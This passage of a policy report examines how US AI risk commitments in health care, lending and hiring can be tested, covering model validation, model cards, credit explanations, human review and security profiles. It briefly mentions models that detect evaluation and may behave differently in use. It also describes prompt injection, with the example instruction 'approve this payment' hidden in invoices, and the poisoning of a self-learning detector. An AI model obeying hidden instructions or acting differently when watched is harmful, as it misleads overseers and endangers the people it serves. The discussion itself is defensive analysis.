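If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than with its own threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were true than at Oregon because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. A national minimum AUC would therefore be a poor guide to how many false alarms a nurse handles.

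The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues left them out on Epic's advice. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model found about 42% of cases there.

A model that passes a local test can still perform worse after deployment because of drift, which is a change in the patients, the data or medical practice. For example, a hospital might open a cancer ward, or a laboratory might start reporting a blood test in different units. Monitoring can catch drift, but it is harder in medicine than in lending because the model can affect the outcome it predicts. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A bank's forecast has much less effect on whether a borrower defaults,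 at least once the bank has made the loan.

### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models, according to a University of Minnesota summary. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

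Government researchers have since published figures from the 2024 survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). They found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records system. The table gives the share of those hospitals that evaluated their models.

| Evaluation in 2024 | Any models | All or most models |
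|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| After deployment | 79% | 58% |

Most of the jump from Nong's figures is not real progress. For 2023, Chang and colleagues put the shares at 80% for accuracy testing and 73% for bias testing, far above Nong's from the same survey. But 63% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy that year, and 44% for bias, which is close to what Nong reported. The two studies probably differed in how they counted hospitals that had tested only a few models. Testing did improve somewhat on the stricter count, with the share of hospitals evaluating all or most of their models for bias rising from 44% to 57%.

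Hospitals also reported these results themselves, and only about half of them responded. Most hospitals that reported no evaluation said they didn't know whether there had been one, which is a little alarming because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Three-quarters of hospitals held several groups accountable for evaluation, and a quarter held four groups accountable. Chang and colleagues liken this to the layers of checking in a bank, but bank regulators also specified what validators should do. The survey did not establish what the hospitals' tests found, or whether any hospital switched off a model as a result.

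Local testing is therefore common but not a firm duty. The Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance sets no method for monitoring quality, so "valid and reliable" has dropped out of that document.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

Medical devices come under stricter rules, which raise the different problem of how to review software updates. Retraining software on new data may improve it, but the FDA reviewed only the old version. Requiring a new application for every update would be slow, but allowing updates without any review would make the original approval meaningless.

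The FDA handles changes after authorisation through predetermined change control plans. The developer submits a plan with its original application, and if the FDA authorises it, the developer can later make the changes it covers without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact.

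The method includes acceptance criteria that an update has to meet. Suppose a program looks for bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might let the developer retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version to hospitals, provided that it finds at least 92% of bleeds in a test set that the developer never used for training. Finding tumours as well would be a new use outside the plan, so the developer would need to go back to the FDA.

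A version that falls short of the limit can still pass a small test by luck. With a true rate of 90%, it would reach 92% on a test set of 100 bleeds about 32% of the time. If the developer tried five such versions, each on a fresh set of 100 bleeds, the chance that at least one would pass is 86%. A good plan would therefore use a larger sample, and would limit the number of attempts or require a margin above 92%.

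On paper, this is the most complete answer to the five questions so far. The developer is responsible, the plan specifies the records, the test and the pass mark, and the FDA can act against a device that departs from the plan, so the commitment easily survives. But plans are optional and cover only software that the FDA regulates as a device, so exempt decision support software has no such limits. An update that passes the developer's test may still perform worse in a particular hospital, so a plan does not replace local validation.

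### Evidence that a hiring tool works

An employer's equivalent of a back-test is a study of whether a tool's scores predict job performance. The employer scores a group of applicants or current employees, measures how well they do the job, and calculates the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Suppose the correlation between a tool's scores and workers' performance is 0.2. If both follow a bell curve, someone who scores above the median has a 56% chance of being an above-median worker, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. That small advantage might be worth having for a company that hires thousands of people. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, a correlation is generally acceptable if chance would produce one as strong less than one time in 20. Chance would produce a correlation of 0.2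 about one time in 200 with 200 employees, so the tool would qualify, but about one time in eight with 60 employees, so it would fail.

Like banks, employers never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done. Their measure of performance may also be poor. If managers' ratings favour people who resemble the managers, a tool that predicts the ratings well will reproduce that preference. An employer can instead show that a test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, but this is hard to do for a score based on facial expressions or word choice.

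New York City's bias audit does not require evidence of job performance, which takes months to collect and applies to one kind of job. An auditor can compare groups using selection records as soon as the tool has processed enough applicants.

Federal law has put some pressure on employers to collect that evidence when a tool had unequal effects, but the Justice Department's 2026 opinion weakened that pressure. There is a formula for checking whether a hiring tool is "fair", but employers don't have to routinely test whether it is "valid and reliable".

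### Testing actions in the Generative AI Profile

Outcomes are harder to define for systems that write text. The Generative AI Profile has many suggested actions on testing, and three of them show how widely they vary.

Action MS-2.5-006 is to "regularly review security and safety guardrails", especially when people use the system in new circumstances. The review includes the organisation's original reasons for judging the system safe to deploy. MS-4.2-002 is to "evaluate GAI system performance in real-world scenarios" (GAI is generative AI) to find problems that controlled tests miss. MS-2.13-001 is to "create measurement error models for pre-deployment metrics", which estimate how far a test score might differ from what it is supposed to measure.

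| | Review guardrails | Test in real-world scenarios | Model measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Suggested roles | Suggested roles | Suggested roles |
| Required evidence | None | Suggested record of results | Suggested record of bias and variance |
| Test method | None | None | A type of analysis, but no procedure |
| Pass mark | None | None | None |
| Outside checker | None | None | None |

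All three are sensible, but by themselves they do not make the commitment testable. "Regularly" could mean weekly or every other year, and one employee trying the chatbot for an afternoon could count as a real-world scenario.

The action on measurement error is the most useful, because it deals with a mistake that is easy to make. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions and has another language model grade the answers, and the grader accepts 90% of them. The bank then has people check a sample. They find that the grader accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. If t is the true share of right answers, then

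0.90 = 0.98t + 0.40(1 − t)

which gives t = 0.86. The chatbot gets about 14% of the questions wrong, not 10%.

NIST's profile also suggests that organisations record when people override a generative system, much as the bank regulators suggested for models in 2011. The regulators treated frequent overrides as a sign that the model might need revision, but the profile suggests examining only whether overrides relate to content provenance, meaning where content came from and how it has changed. A bank that did only what the profile suggests could miss chatbot mistakes that its staff had already noticed.

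### NIST's evaluation guidance of 2026

NIST has since begun to provide some of the missing methods. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft on automated benchmarks, which a computer can run and grade. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark for a stated objective, how to run it, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

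A second publication covers the statistics. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, show how to estimate the difficulty of each question and the uncertainty of the overall score. In its simplest form, a model of this kind is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that a system answers a particular question correctly. This helps because two systems with the same score may have failed on very different questions. Uncertainty matters too. A system that gets 85% on 500 independent questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a rival with 87% may not be any better.

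For an organisation that wants to test its own use of AI, the most relevant document is probably NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Its four stages take an organisation from its own objectives to a set of test events that produce data on what it wants to measure. This gives a hospital or bank a procedure to follow. But since each organisation designs its own events, two banks could follow the procedure correctly and be unable to compare their results.

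Testing after deployment is less developed than testing before it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers and concludes that validated methods are still at an early stage. Its open questions include who should monitor what, when and how. The bank regulators had at least outlined answers to all of these for conventional models in 2011.

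None of this guidance is binding, and little of it specifies what result is good enough. NAAIMES (2026), a document on automated evaluations from an international network of government bodies, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. That is reasonable for a technical text, since the right pass mark depends on how a system is used, but it means that evaluators still have no pass mark to apply even as their methods improve.

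### Benchmark scores and a particular use

Suppose a bank wants to use a language model to answer customers, and the supplier says the model scored 97% on a benchmark of financial questions. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, separates several things the bank would need to know. One is construct validity, whether the benchmark measures the intended ability. Multiple-choice exam questions may measure recall of textbook facts more than the ability to explain a fee. Another is external validity, whether the result holds in a different setting.

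A different mix of questions in deployment can be enough to make a benchmark score misleading. Suppose the model answers 98% of routine questions correctly but only 50% of questions from people who are behind on their payments. If such questions make up 2% of the benchmark, the model scores 97%. If they make up 20% of what the bank's customers ask, its accuracy falls to 88%, and most of the mistakes affect customers who are already in financial difficulty.

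The model may also have seen the questions during training, in which case the score partly reflects memory. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Testing on unseen data solves that problem but not the others. Rao and colleagues add that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

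Reliability needs its own test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is not enough. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that five customers who ask it will all get the right answer is only 59%. An average score of 90% would not distinguish this chatbot from one that always answers the same nine questions in ten correctly and always fails on the tenth, even though the second chatbot is much easier to fix.

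Benchmarks are still useful for ruling out weak models with little effort, and a bad score is often more informative than a good one. To find out whether a chatbot works for its own customers, the bank could adapt the 2011 method. It might decide in advance that at most 2% of answers may be wrong, have specialists check 400 real conversations a month, and repeat the check whenever the supplier updates the model. Eight wrong answers would be exactly at the limit, and 14 or more would be hard to attribute to chance. The specialists' judgment would replace a borrower's default as the observed outcome, so the bank would also have to measure how often two specialists disagree about the same answer.

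## Explanations, notices, human review and appeals

Testing shows how often a system goes wrong across many cases, but a patient, borrower or job applicant usually wants to know about their own case. The AI RMF addresses this under two of its characteristics of trustworthy AI, "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable", and in its outcomes on human oversight. An organisation should explain its model and interpret the output in context (Measure 2.9), define its processes for human oversight (Map 3.5), and let the people affected report problems and appeal (Measure 3.3). NIST does not specify what an explanation must contain, who should receive it, or how soon an organisation must answer an appeal.

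### The label on hospital prediction tools

The most detailed rule on explanations is in health care. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In January 2024, ONC's HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts.

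ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists 31 "source attributes" that the software must be able to show for each predictive tool. Such a display is often called a model card or a nutrition label. The table gives some of the attributes, with invented entries for a sepsis model.

| Subject | Attributes include | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the tool produces, who paid for it | A risk score from 0 to 100, funded by the vendor |
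| Purpose | Intended patients, users and role in the decision | Adults on general wards; informs a nurse |
| Cautions | Unsuitable uses, known limitations | Not for patients already on antibiotics |
| Development | Who was in the training data, which personal characteristics are inputs | 400,000 stays at three hospitals; uses age and sex |
| Performance | Validity and fairness, in the developer's data and elsewhere | AUC of 0.80 in the developer's data; no outside data |
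| Maintenance | How often the developer monitors and updates the tool | Yearly |

Developers may mark some attributes as unavailable, including all those on external validation. That is a large gap, since it took an external test to expose the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model. If HTI-1 had existed then, Epic could have shown only its own, higher AUC on the card. But developers must also update these entries when they learn new information, so the Michigan researchers' lower figure should eventually have appeared beside it.

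Developers of record software must fill in the card only for tools they supply. If a hospital connects another company's sepsis model to its records, the record software must provide the 31 fields, but the software's developer does not have to complete them. For the tools they supply, developers must also analyse and reduce risks and publish a summary of how they do so. The card is for users the hospital selects, and HTI-1 gives patients no right to see it.

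Transparency remains a requirement in HTI-1. An inspector can open the software and check whether the required fields are present and filled in, and two inspectors would probably agree. They would find it harder to judge the quality of the entries, because ONC did not specify which measure of validity to report.

### The end of the federal requirement

In December 2025 ONC proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model card requirement. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, ONC gave four reasons: most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information, the expected savings and benefits had not appeared, other technology companies in health care did not have to meet the same requirement, and removing it would promote innovation by reducing the burden on developers.

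ONC supported the first of these by noting that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" having opened or changed a source attribute. This is weak evidence, because a hospital has little reason to publish a log of who read a model card. California's inquiry, which began in 2022, found that many hospitals had little insight into how their vendors' tools worked and relied on the vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased. This shows that hospitals need more information, but not that they would use a model card to get it.

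Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) argues that the card's main readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, and accepts that few clinicians read it at the bedside. This seems right, because a nurse who has just received a sepsis alert needs to see the patient, while a purchasing committee has weeks to ask where the training data came from.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14. ONC removed the model card requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also removes the duties to manage the tools' risks and keep the information up to date. The $1.55 billion is the estimated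 saving from the whole rule, so it gives little indication of what the cards cost.

HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. As of early December, the HTI-1 requirements therefore remain formally in force for about three more weeks. After that, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to negotiate for them, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them, but a rural hospital with one supplier may not be able to.

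The change also makes it harder for hospitals to carry out their Section 1557 duty to look for tools that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs. Hospitals will still have that duty, but they will lose the card, which listed many of these inputs in a standard place.

### Voluntary model cards

Model cards predate HTI-1. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* describes how machine-learning researchers proposed them for developers to report on new models, with nine sections ranging from intended use to ethical considerations. Developers could go back to voluntary cards, which some hospitals already use. CHAI, which co-wrote the health guidance with the Joint Commission, introduced its own card in 36 health systems in 2025, according to the California Department of Justice.

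Voluntary model cards tend to be most complete where disclosure is easiest. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared cards with ethical guidelines and found that almost all the cards stated a model's intended uses. Fewer mentioned limitations or inappropriate uses. None explained how the model reached its outputs, and none discussed tradeoffs such as accuracy against fairness, although the guidelines often did. Developers benefit from telling buyers what a model is for, but may lose sales if they disclose where it fails. HTI-1's main addition was to require the disclosures that developers have reason to avoid.

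Even a good model card helps only if clinicians have time to read it. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study of a European clinical network, reports that clinicians lack training, time and relevant information from manufacturers, and that model cards are not yet widely used. It proposes compulsory standard documents like the leaflets that come with medicines.

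### Reasons for refusing credit

In lending, the explanation goes to the person affected. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, a letter that cites only the lender's internal policies or a low credit score is not specific enough. The lender could write "Your income is too low for the amount you requested" if that was the actual reason.

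The official commentary on the regulation describes how to find the reasons. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or below the average of all applicants. It may use another method if the results are substantially similar. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

This works well for a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns its own points. A machine-learning model may instead penalise a combination of factors. Suppose an applicant scores 100 points less than a typical successful applicant and differs in three ways. A high card balance alone would lower the score by 30 points. A new job or several recent loan applications would each lower it by 10 alone, but together they would lower it by 80. The high balance combined with either one would lower it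 by 40.

| Factor | Points lost if it were the only difference | Points regained by fixing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card balance | 30 | 20 | 26.7 |
| New job | 10 | 60 | 36.7 |
| Recent loan applications | 10 | 60 | 36.7 |

The card balance is the most important reason under one method and the least important under another. The Shapley value, a common compromise, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. With three factors, the lender can list them all, but with 300 inputs, the choice of method may determine which four reasons the applicant sees. An applicant who pays off the card because it headed the list would regain only 20 of the 100 points.

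The duty to give specific reasons has no exception for models that are hard to explain, so a lender that cannot find the reasons should not use the model to refuse people. This commitment clearly survives because the lender is responsible, the letter is evidence, the commentary describes a method, and regulators or applicants can take the lender to court. However, a lender can give an accurate reason for a foolish refusal, and the duty does not include a right to appeal. Applicants can dispute errors in a credit report under a separate law, and a specific reason helps them know where to look.

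The partnership of regulators and financial firms behind the FS AI RMF has also produced guidance on explainability and data practices, which the U.S. Treasury describes as part of a coordinated series with the framework. According to Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, the explainability paper sets out challenges and best practices for institutions that develop, implement and support AI. The other paper, on "data nutrition labeling", offers a structured way to evaluate the quality of the data behind an AI system.

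The two papers address different problems. A lender could accurately explain that it refused someone because of a missed payment, and still be wrong because the payment belonged to another customer with the same name. A data label might reveal that the supplier matches records by name alone, which no explanation of the model would show. But data labels are an optional best practice, while lenders are required to send a refusal letter.

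### Notices and appeals in hiring

Job applicants are told less than borrowers are. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated tool. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess, and it can appear in the job advertisement or on the employer's careers page. Candidates can also find out what kind of data the tool uses, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

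Candidates receive all of this information before the decision. They may learn that a tool will assess "problem solving" in a recorded interview, but the law does not entitle them to a score or a reason afterwards. The advance notice is most useful to someone who needs an accommodation. An applicant with a stammer who knows about a speech-scoring tool ten days ahead can ask for a written test. Disability law may require the employer to offer one, even though the city's rule does not.

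PEAT's framework goes further by including appeals, which it groups with incidents in one focus area. This grouping makes sense because if five deaf applicants appeal against the same video test, the test is probably faulty. For an appeal to work, the applicant has to know that software was involved, have some idea of what went wrong, and reach somebody who can change the result before the job is filled. PEAT's framework guarantees none of these, and an employer could show that it had an appeals address without ever having reversed a decision.

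A firmer commitment would require someone who did not make the original decision to reply to appeals within a fixed number of days. It would also require a yearly count of appeals and reversals. No reversal rate is obviously correct, but zero reversals in 400 appeals would be a reason to ask how appeals are reviewed.

### Labels on machine-made content

People affected by generative AI may not know there is anything to question. The Generative AI Profile therefore emphasises content provenance and suggests techniques such as watermarks (signals hidden in the content) and metadata (information attached to the file). NIST lets organisations choose the technique and decide how reliable it must be.

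California has turned part of this into law. Its AI Transparency Act covers providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure that includes the provider's name, the system and the time of creation, and must offer a free tool that detects it. They must also let users add a visible label. An outsider can test the hidden disclosure fairly easily by generating 100 images, running them through the tool, and repeating the test after cropping or compressing the files. The act does not cover text, which is harder to mark because people can reword it.

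Labels are much better at showing that something is machine-made than that it is not. Suppose half of 1,000 images come from AI systems and 80% of those still have a readable label. Of the 600 unlabeled images, 100 are machine-made, or one in six. If people learn to trust anything unlabeled, those 100 may deceive them more easily than before. A label also doesn't show whether the content is accurate, since a bank's chatbot can identify itself as AI and then misstate a fee.

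### What a human reviewer needs

People seem to value human review more than most kinds of disclosure. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that 84% of workshop participants rated human review of the decision as essential, compared with 60% for being told that AI was used and 24% for a general explanation of how the model works. But "human review" can mean anything from a doctor re-examining the patient to a clerk approving the decision with a click.

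California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, finalised in 2025, are unusually specific about what counts as human involvement. The human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. These conditions are sensible, and the need for other information is easy to overlook. A reviewer who sees only the model's score and its summary of the file can do little more than check whether the two agree, and can't catch a misread payslip, for example, without seeing the payslip.

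The regulations have a side effect like that of New York's hiring law. A system with human involvement in this sense falls outside the rules on automated decisions, so businesses have a reason to claim that their reviewers meet the conditions, which do not include a minimum review time.

Whether any human review takes place can depend on how much time reviewers spend on each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. The doctors were qualified and had the power to overrule the system, and on paper a physician was responsible for each refusal, but at that speed they could not have opened a patient's file.

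A reviewer can also have the formal power to overrule a model but little practical freedom to use it. If loan officers have to write a page of justification to reject the model's answer but can accept it with one click, most will accept it when they are busy. So will someone whose manager tracks how often they disagree with the model. The OCC's examiner framework includes human control among its components, and examiners could usefully ask about workload and incentives under that component.

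### Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested both human review and explanations. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states short descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some cases, the clinicians also saw an AI model's prediction. Some models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction.

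| What the clinician saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' performance more than the standard models raised it. Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This casts doubt on the hope that an explanation lets a professional notice when a model is wrong. However, the clinicians were completing an online survey and might have been more careful with a patient present.

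Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, into two groups. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult a language model's advice. For one group, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, and the other scored 85%. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about twice as large, or some 23 points. The trial was small, and real advice would not be wrong half the time. But doctors could miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer, because they may stop checking for them.

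Many clinicians still reached the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong, so neither experiment shows that human review is useless. But a safety case that relies on reviewers to catch nearly every error would need much stronger evidence that they can do so than their professional role provides.

### Auditing the review itself

An auditor can easily confirm that a human was present by checking that the system's log has a name, a time and a click for every decision. To find out whether the review worked, the auditor also has to know which decisions were wrong, and the log does not contain that.

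How often reviewers overrule the system doesn't show how well they catch its errors. Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. A careful reviewer corrects 300 of the errors and overturns 95 correct decisions. A careless reviewer who overturns 395 decisions at random has the same override rate but would correct only about 20 errors on average.

| | Decisions overturned | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors at the end |
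|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Careful reviewer | 395 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| Careless reviewer | 395 | about 20 | about 375 | about 855 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of just under 4%, and their logs could look identical, but one removes two-fifths of the errors while the other makes the process much worse than having no reviewer.

Real override figures have the same limitation. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, which is running in six states, private vendors use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic cites records from Texas in which the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the total to 84%. If the reviewers overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved 22 of every 38 requests it had not approved, or 58%, so the review was not a formality. But the AI may have referred those requests to reviewers as unclear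 rather than rejecting them, and the figures do not show whether the reviewers' extra approvals were right.

HTI-1 made a modest start on collecting such records by requiring certified software to let users record whether they accepted, ignored or overrode an alert, with the date and place. But ONC applied this requirement to alerts based on medical evidence and rules, not to predictive tools, where it would arguably have been more useful.

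A better test is to give reviewers cases with known answers. Airport security does this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see and counting how many they report. A bank could mix 100 altered files into a month's loan reviews. If a reviewer caught 60, the reviewer's true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to distinguish a working check from a reviewer who approves almost everything. The bank should also include unaltered files with known answers, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 100 altered ones.

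This test takes effort because someone has to prepare realistic errors and make sure that no altered file leads to a real decision. Hospitals would do better to use past cases than to plant false alerts on a busy ward. Still, an auditor could repeat the test, and a bank could decide in advance what share of the errors reviewers must catch. A rule that requires only "human oversight" gives the bank no reason to run the test or set that minimum.

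## Privacy, security and suppliers

Few organisations test their human reviewers with planted errors, so the writer of a profile has little established practice to copy. In computer security, by contrast, companies have kept inventories, restricted access and rehearsed their response to break-ins for decades, and auditors know how to check this work. AI commitments should therefore become concrete fastest where their writers can borrow older controls. Security, privacy and purchasing are good areas to test this idea because all three had detailed rules before the AI RMF existed.

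The AI RMF itself covers these subjects briefly. Under it, an organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience (Measure 2.7) and privacy risk (Measure 2.10), has policies on risks from other companies (Govern 6.1), and monitors what they supply (Manage 3.1).

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST also publishes a general framework for computer security, the Cybersecurity Framework, which has six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and 106 subcategories. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) keeps this structure and explains what AI changes. It covers three situations: an organisation secures its own AI systems, uses AI to defend itself, or faces attackers who use AI. It gives each subcategory a priority from 1 to 3 for each situation, but describes the ranking as subjective.

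The profile links each subcategory to existing laws, standards and research through "informative references". Many lead to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. A company that already follows a control can use these references to see which outcomes the control supports. NIST announced a guide to such references in August (*Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, 2026).

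Where AI adds nothing specific, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply". This phrase appears in 20 of the 30 entries on suppliers, which cover ten subcategories in each of the three situations. This supports the idea about borrowing, since a bank with a good programme for checking software suppliers has already done much of the work.

The older controls are less suited to attacks on what a model learns. Megas and colleagues describe a detector that keeps learning from a company's daily network traffic. An attacker repeatedly sets off its alarm without doing any damage, until the detector learns to treat the behaviour as harmless. Passwords and access limits would not stop this, because the attacker never has to break into the detector. The company has to check the new training data or prevent the detector from learning while in use.

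Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, also needs its own tests. Suppose a tester hides "approve this payment" in 200 invoices and a bank's system obeys none of them. The attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 such invoices would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through. A 1.5% error rate might be excellent for a credit model, but it is less reassuring here because an attacker can keep trying.

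The Cyber AI Profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST released it on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile* to match new federal terminology, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The draft has no links to the AI RMF yet because NIST is revising that framework. Borrowing from older controls has not made the drafting quick, but organisations can use those controls until the profile is final.

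### From an outcome to evidence

The finance sector adapted the Cybersecurity Framework years before it adapted the AI RMF. The Cyber Risk Institute's CRI Profile rewrites NIST's outcomes as "diagnostic statements", which a financial firm compares with its own practice. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services* (2026), a set of voluntary cybersecurity goals from August, includes some of these statements, with examples of evidence. The table shows how one outcome appears in each of the three documents.

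| Document | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework, GV.OC-03 | Understands and manages its legal, regulatory and contractual requirements on cybersecurity, including privacy |
| Cyber AI Profile draft | Also keeps up with fast-changing AI law, and has people oversee compliance |
| CRI Profile, GV.OC-03.01 | Brings its security strategy and policies into line with its obligations, and assigns compliance responsibilities "unambiguously" |
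| Examples of evidence | Policies with their approval and revision history, a tracker of legal changes, board minutes, a chart of who is responsible for what |

This is nearly the same commitment as Govern 1.1 in the AI RMF, which became GV-1.1.1 in the FS AI RMF. The security version is firmer because somebody must be responsible for each obligation. An auditor could pick a recent law on AI, find the date it entered the tracker, and ask the person on the chart what changed because of it. But the auditor has to devise that test, and the tracker and chart are only examples of records, so the diagnostic statement is not testable on its own.

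The law behind it is more demanding. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 makes financial firms protect customer information. Under the bank regulators' guidelines, a bank must regularly test its key security controls, and people independent of the security programme must run or review the tests. The Federal Trade Commission's rule requires most other lenders to have testers try to break into their systems once a year and to scan for weaknesses every six months, unless they monitor those systems continuously. The security commitment therefore remains testable for the computers that hold customer data. But these tests were not designed to check a chatbot's answers, and a system could pass them and still follow a hidden instruction in an invoice.

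### How examiners came to recognise the finance profile

The CRI Profile has a standing with examiners that the FS AI RMF does not yet have. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations, retired its Cybersecurity Assessment Tool on 31 August 2025. In its notice, quoted in the Center for Internet Security's *FFIEC CAT Sunset*, the council told firms that they "may also consider" industry resources such as the CRI Profile. It also held a webinar about the profile in August 2025, FFIEC's *Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) Transition* (2025).

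The Richmond Fed (2025), a regional Federal Reserve bank, recognized the profile without endorsing it. It described the profile as mapped to supervisory expectations, but presented the claim that the profile may help firms assess themselves as the Institute's view. A bank can use another method without breaking any rule.

The profile's main strength is that it draws on a large body of existing regulation. Elevate Consult, a consultancy that sells assessments against the profile, counts 318 diagnostic statements that bring together more than 3,500 regulatory expectations, or about eleven per statement. A bank that answers one statement well can reuse that answer with several regulators, and an examiner can trace it to a familiar rule.

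The FS AI RMF has the same publisher as the CRI Profile, the older cybersecurity profile for finance, and a similar format. KPMG lists the CRI Profile and FFIEC guidance among the framework's sources. The framework can draw on existing guidance for supplier checks and incident response, as the CRI Profile did. It has much less to draw on for generative AI, because the bank regulators excluded generative AI from their model guidance. The CRI Profile's history also suggests that progress may be slow. Its first version came out in 2018, about seven years before the FFIEC retired its own tool.

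### Privacy objectives and existing law

Two privacy objectives in the FS AI RMF show how much the law already required. Measure 2.10.1 covers privacy risks and incidents. Under Measure 2.10.3, as Illinois Lawyer Now paraphrases it, an organisation has procedures for tracking people's consent and handling their requests to exercise their data rights.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) addresses similar issues for US health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle patient data for them.

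| Part of the objective | Hospitals under HIPAA | Banks under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Examine and document privacy risks | Must analyse risks to electronic patient data and keep the record for six years | Must assess risks to customer information |
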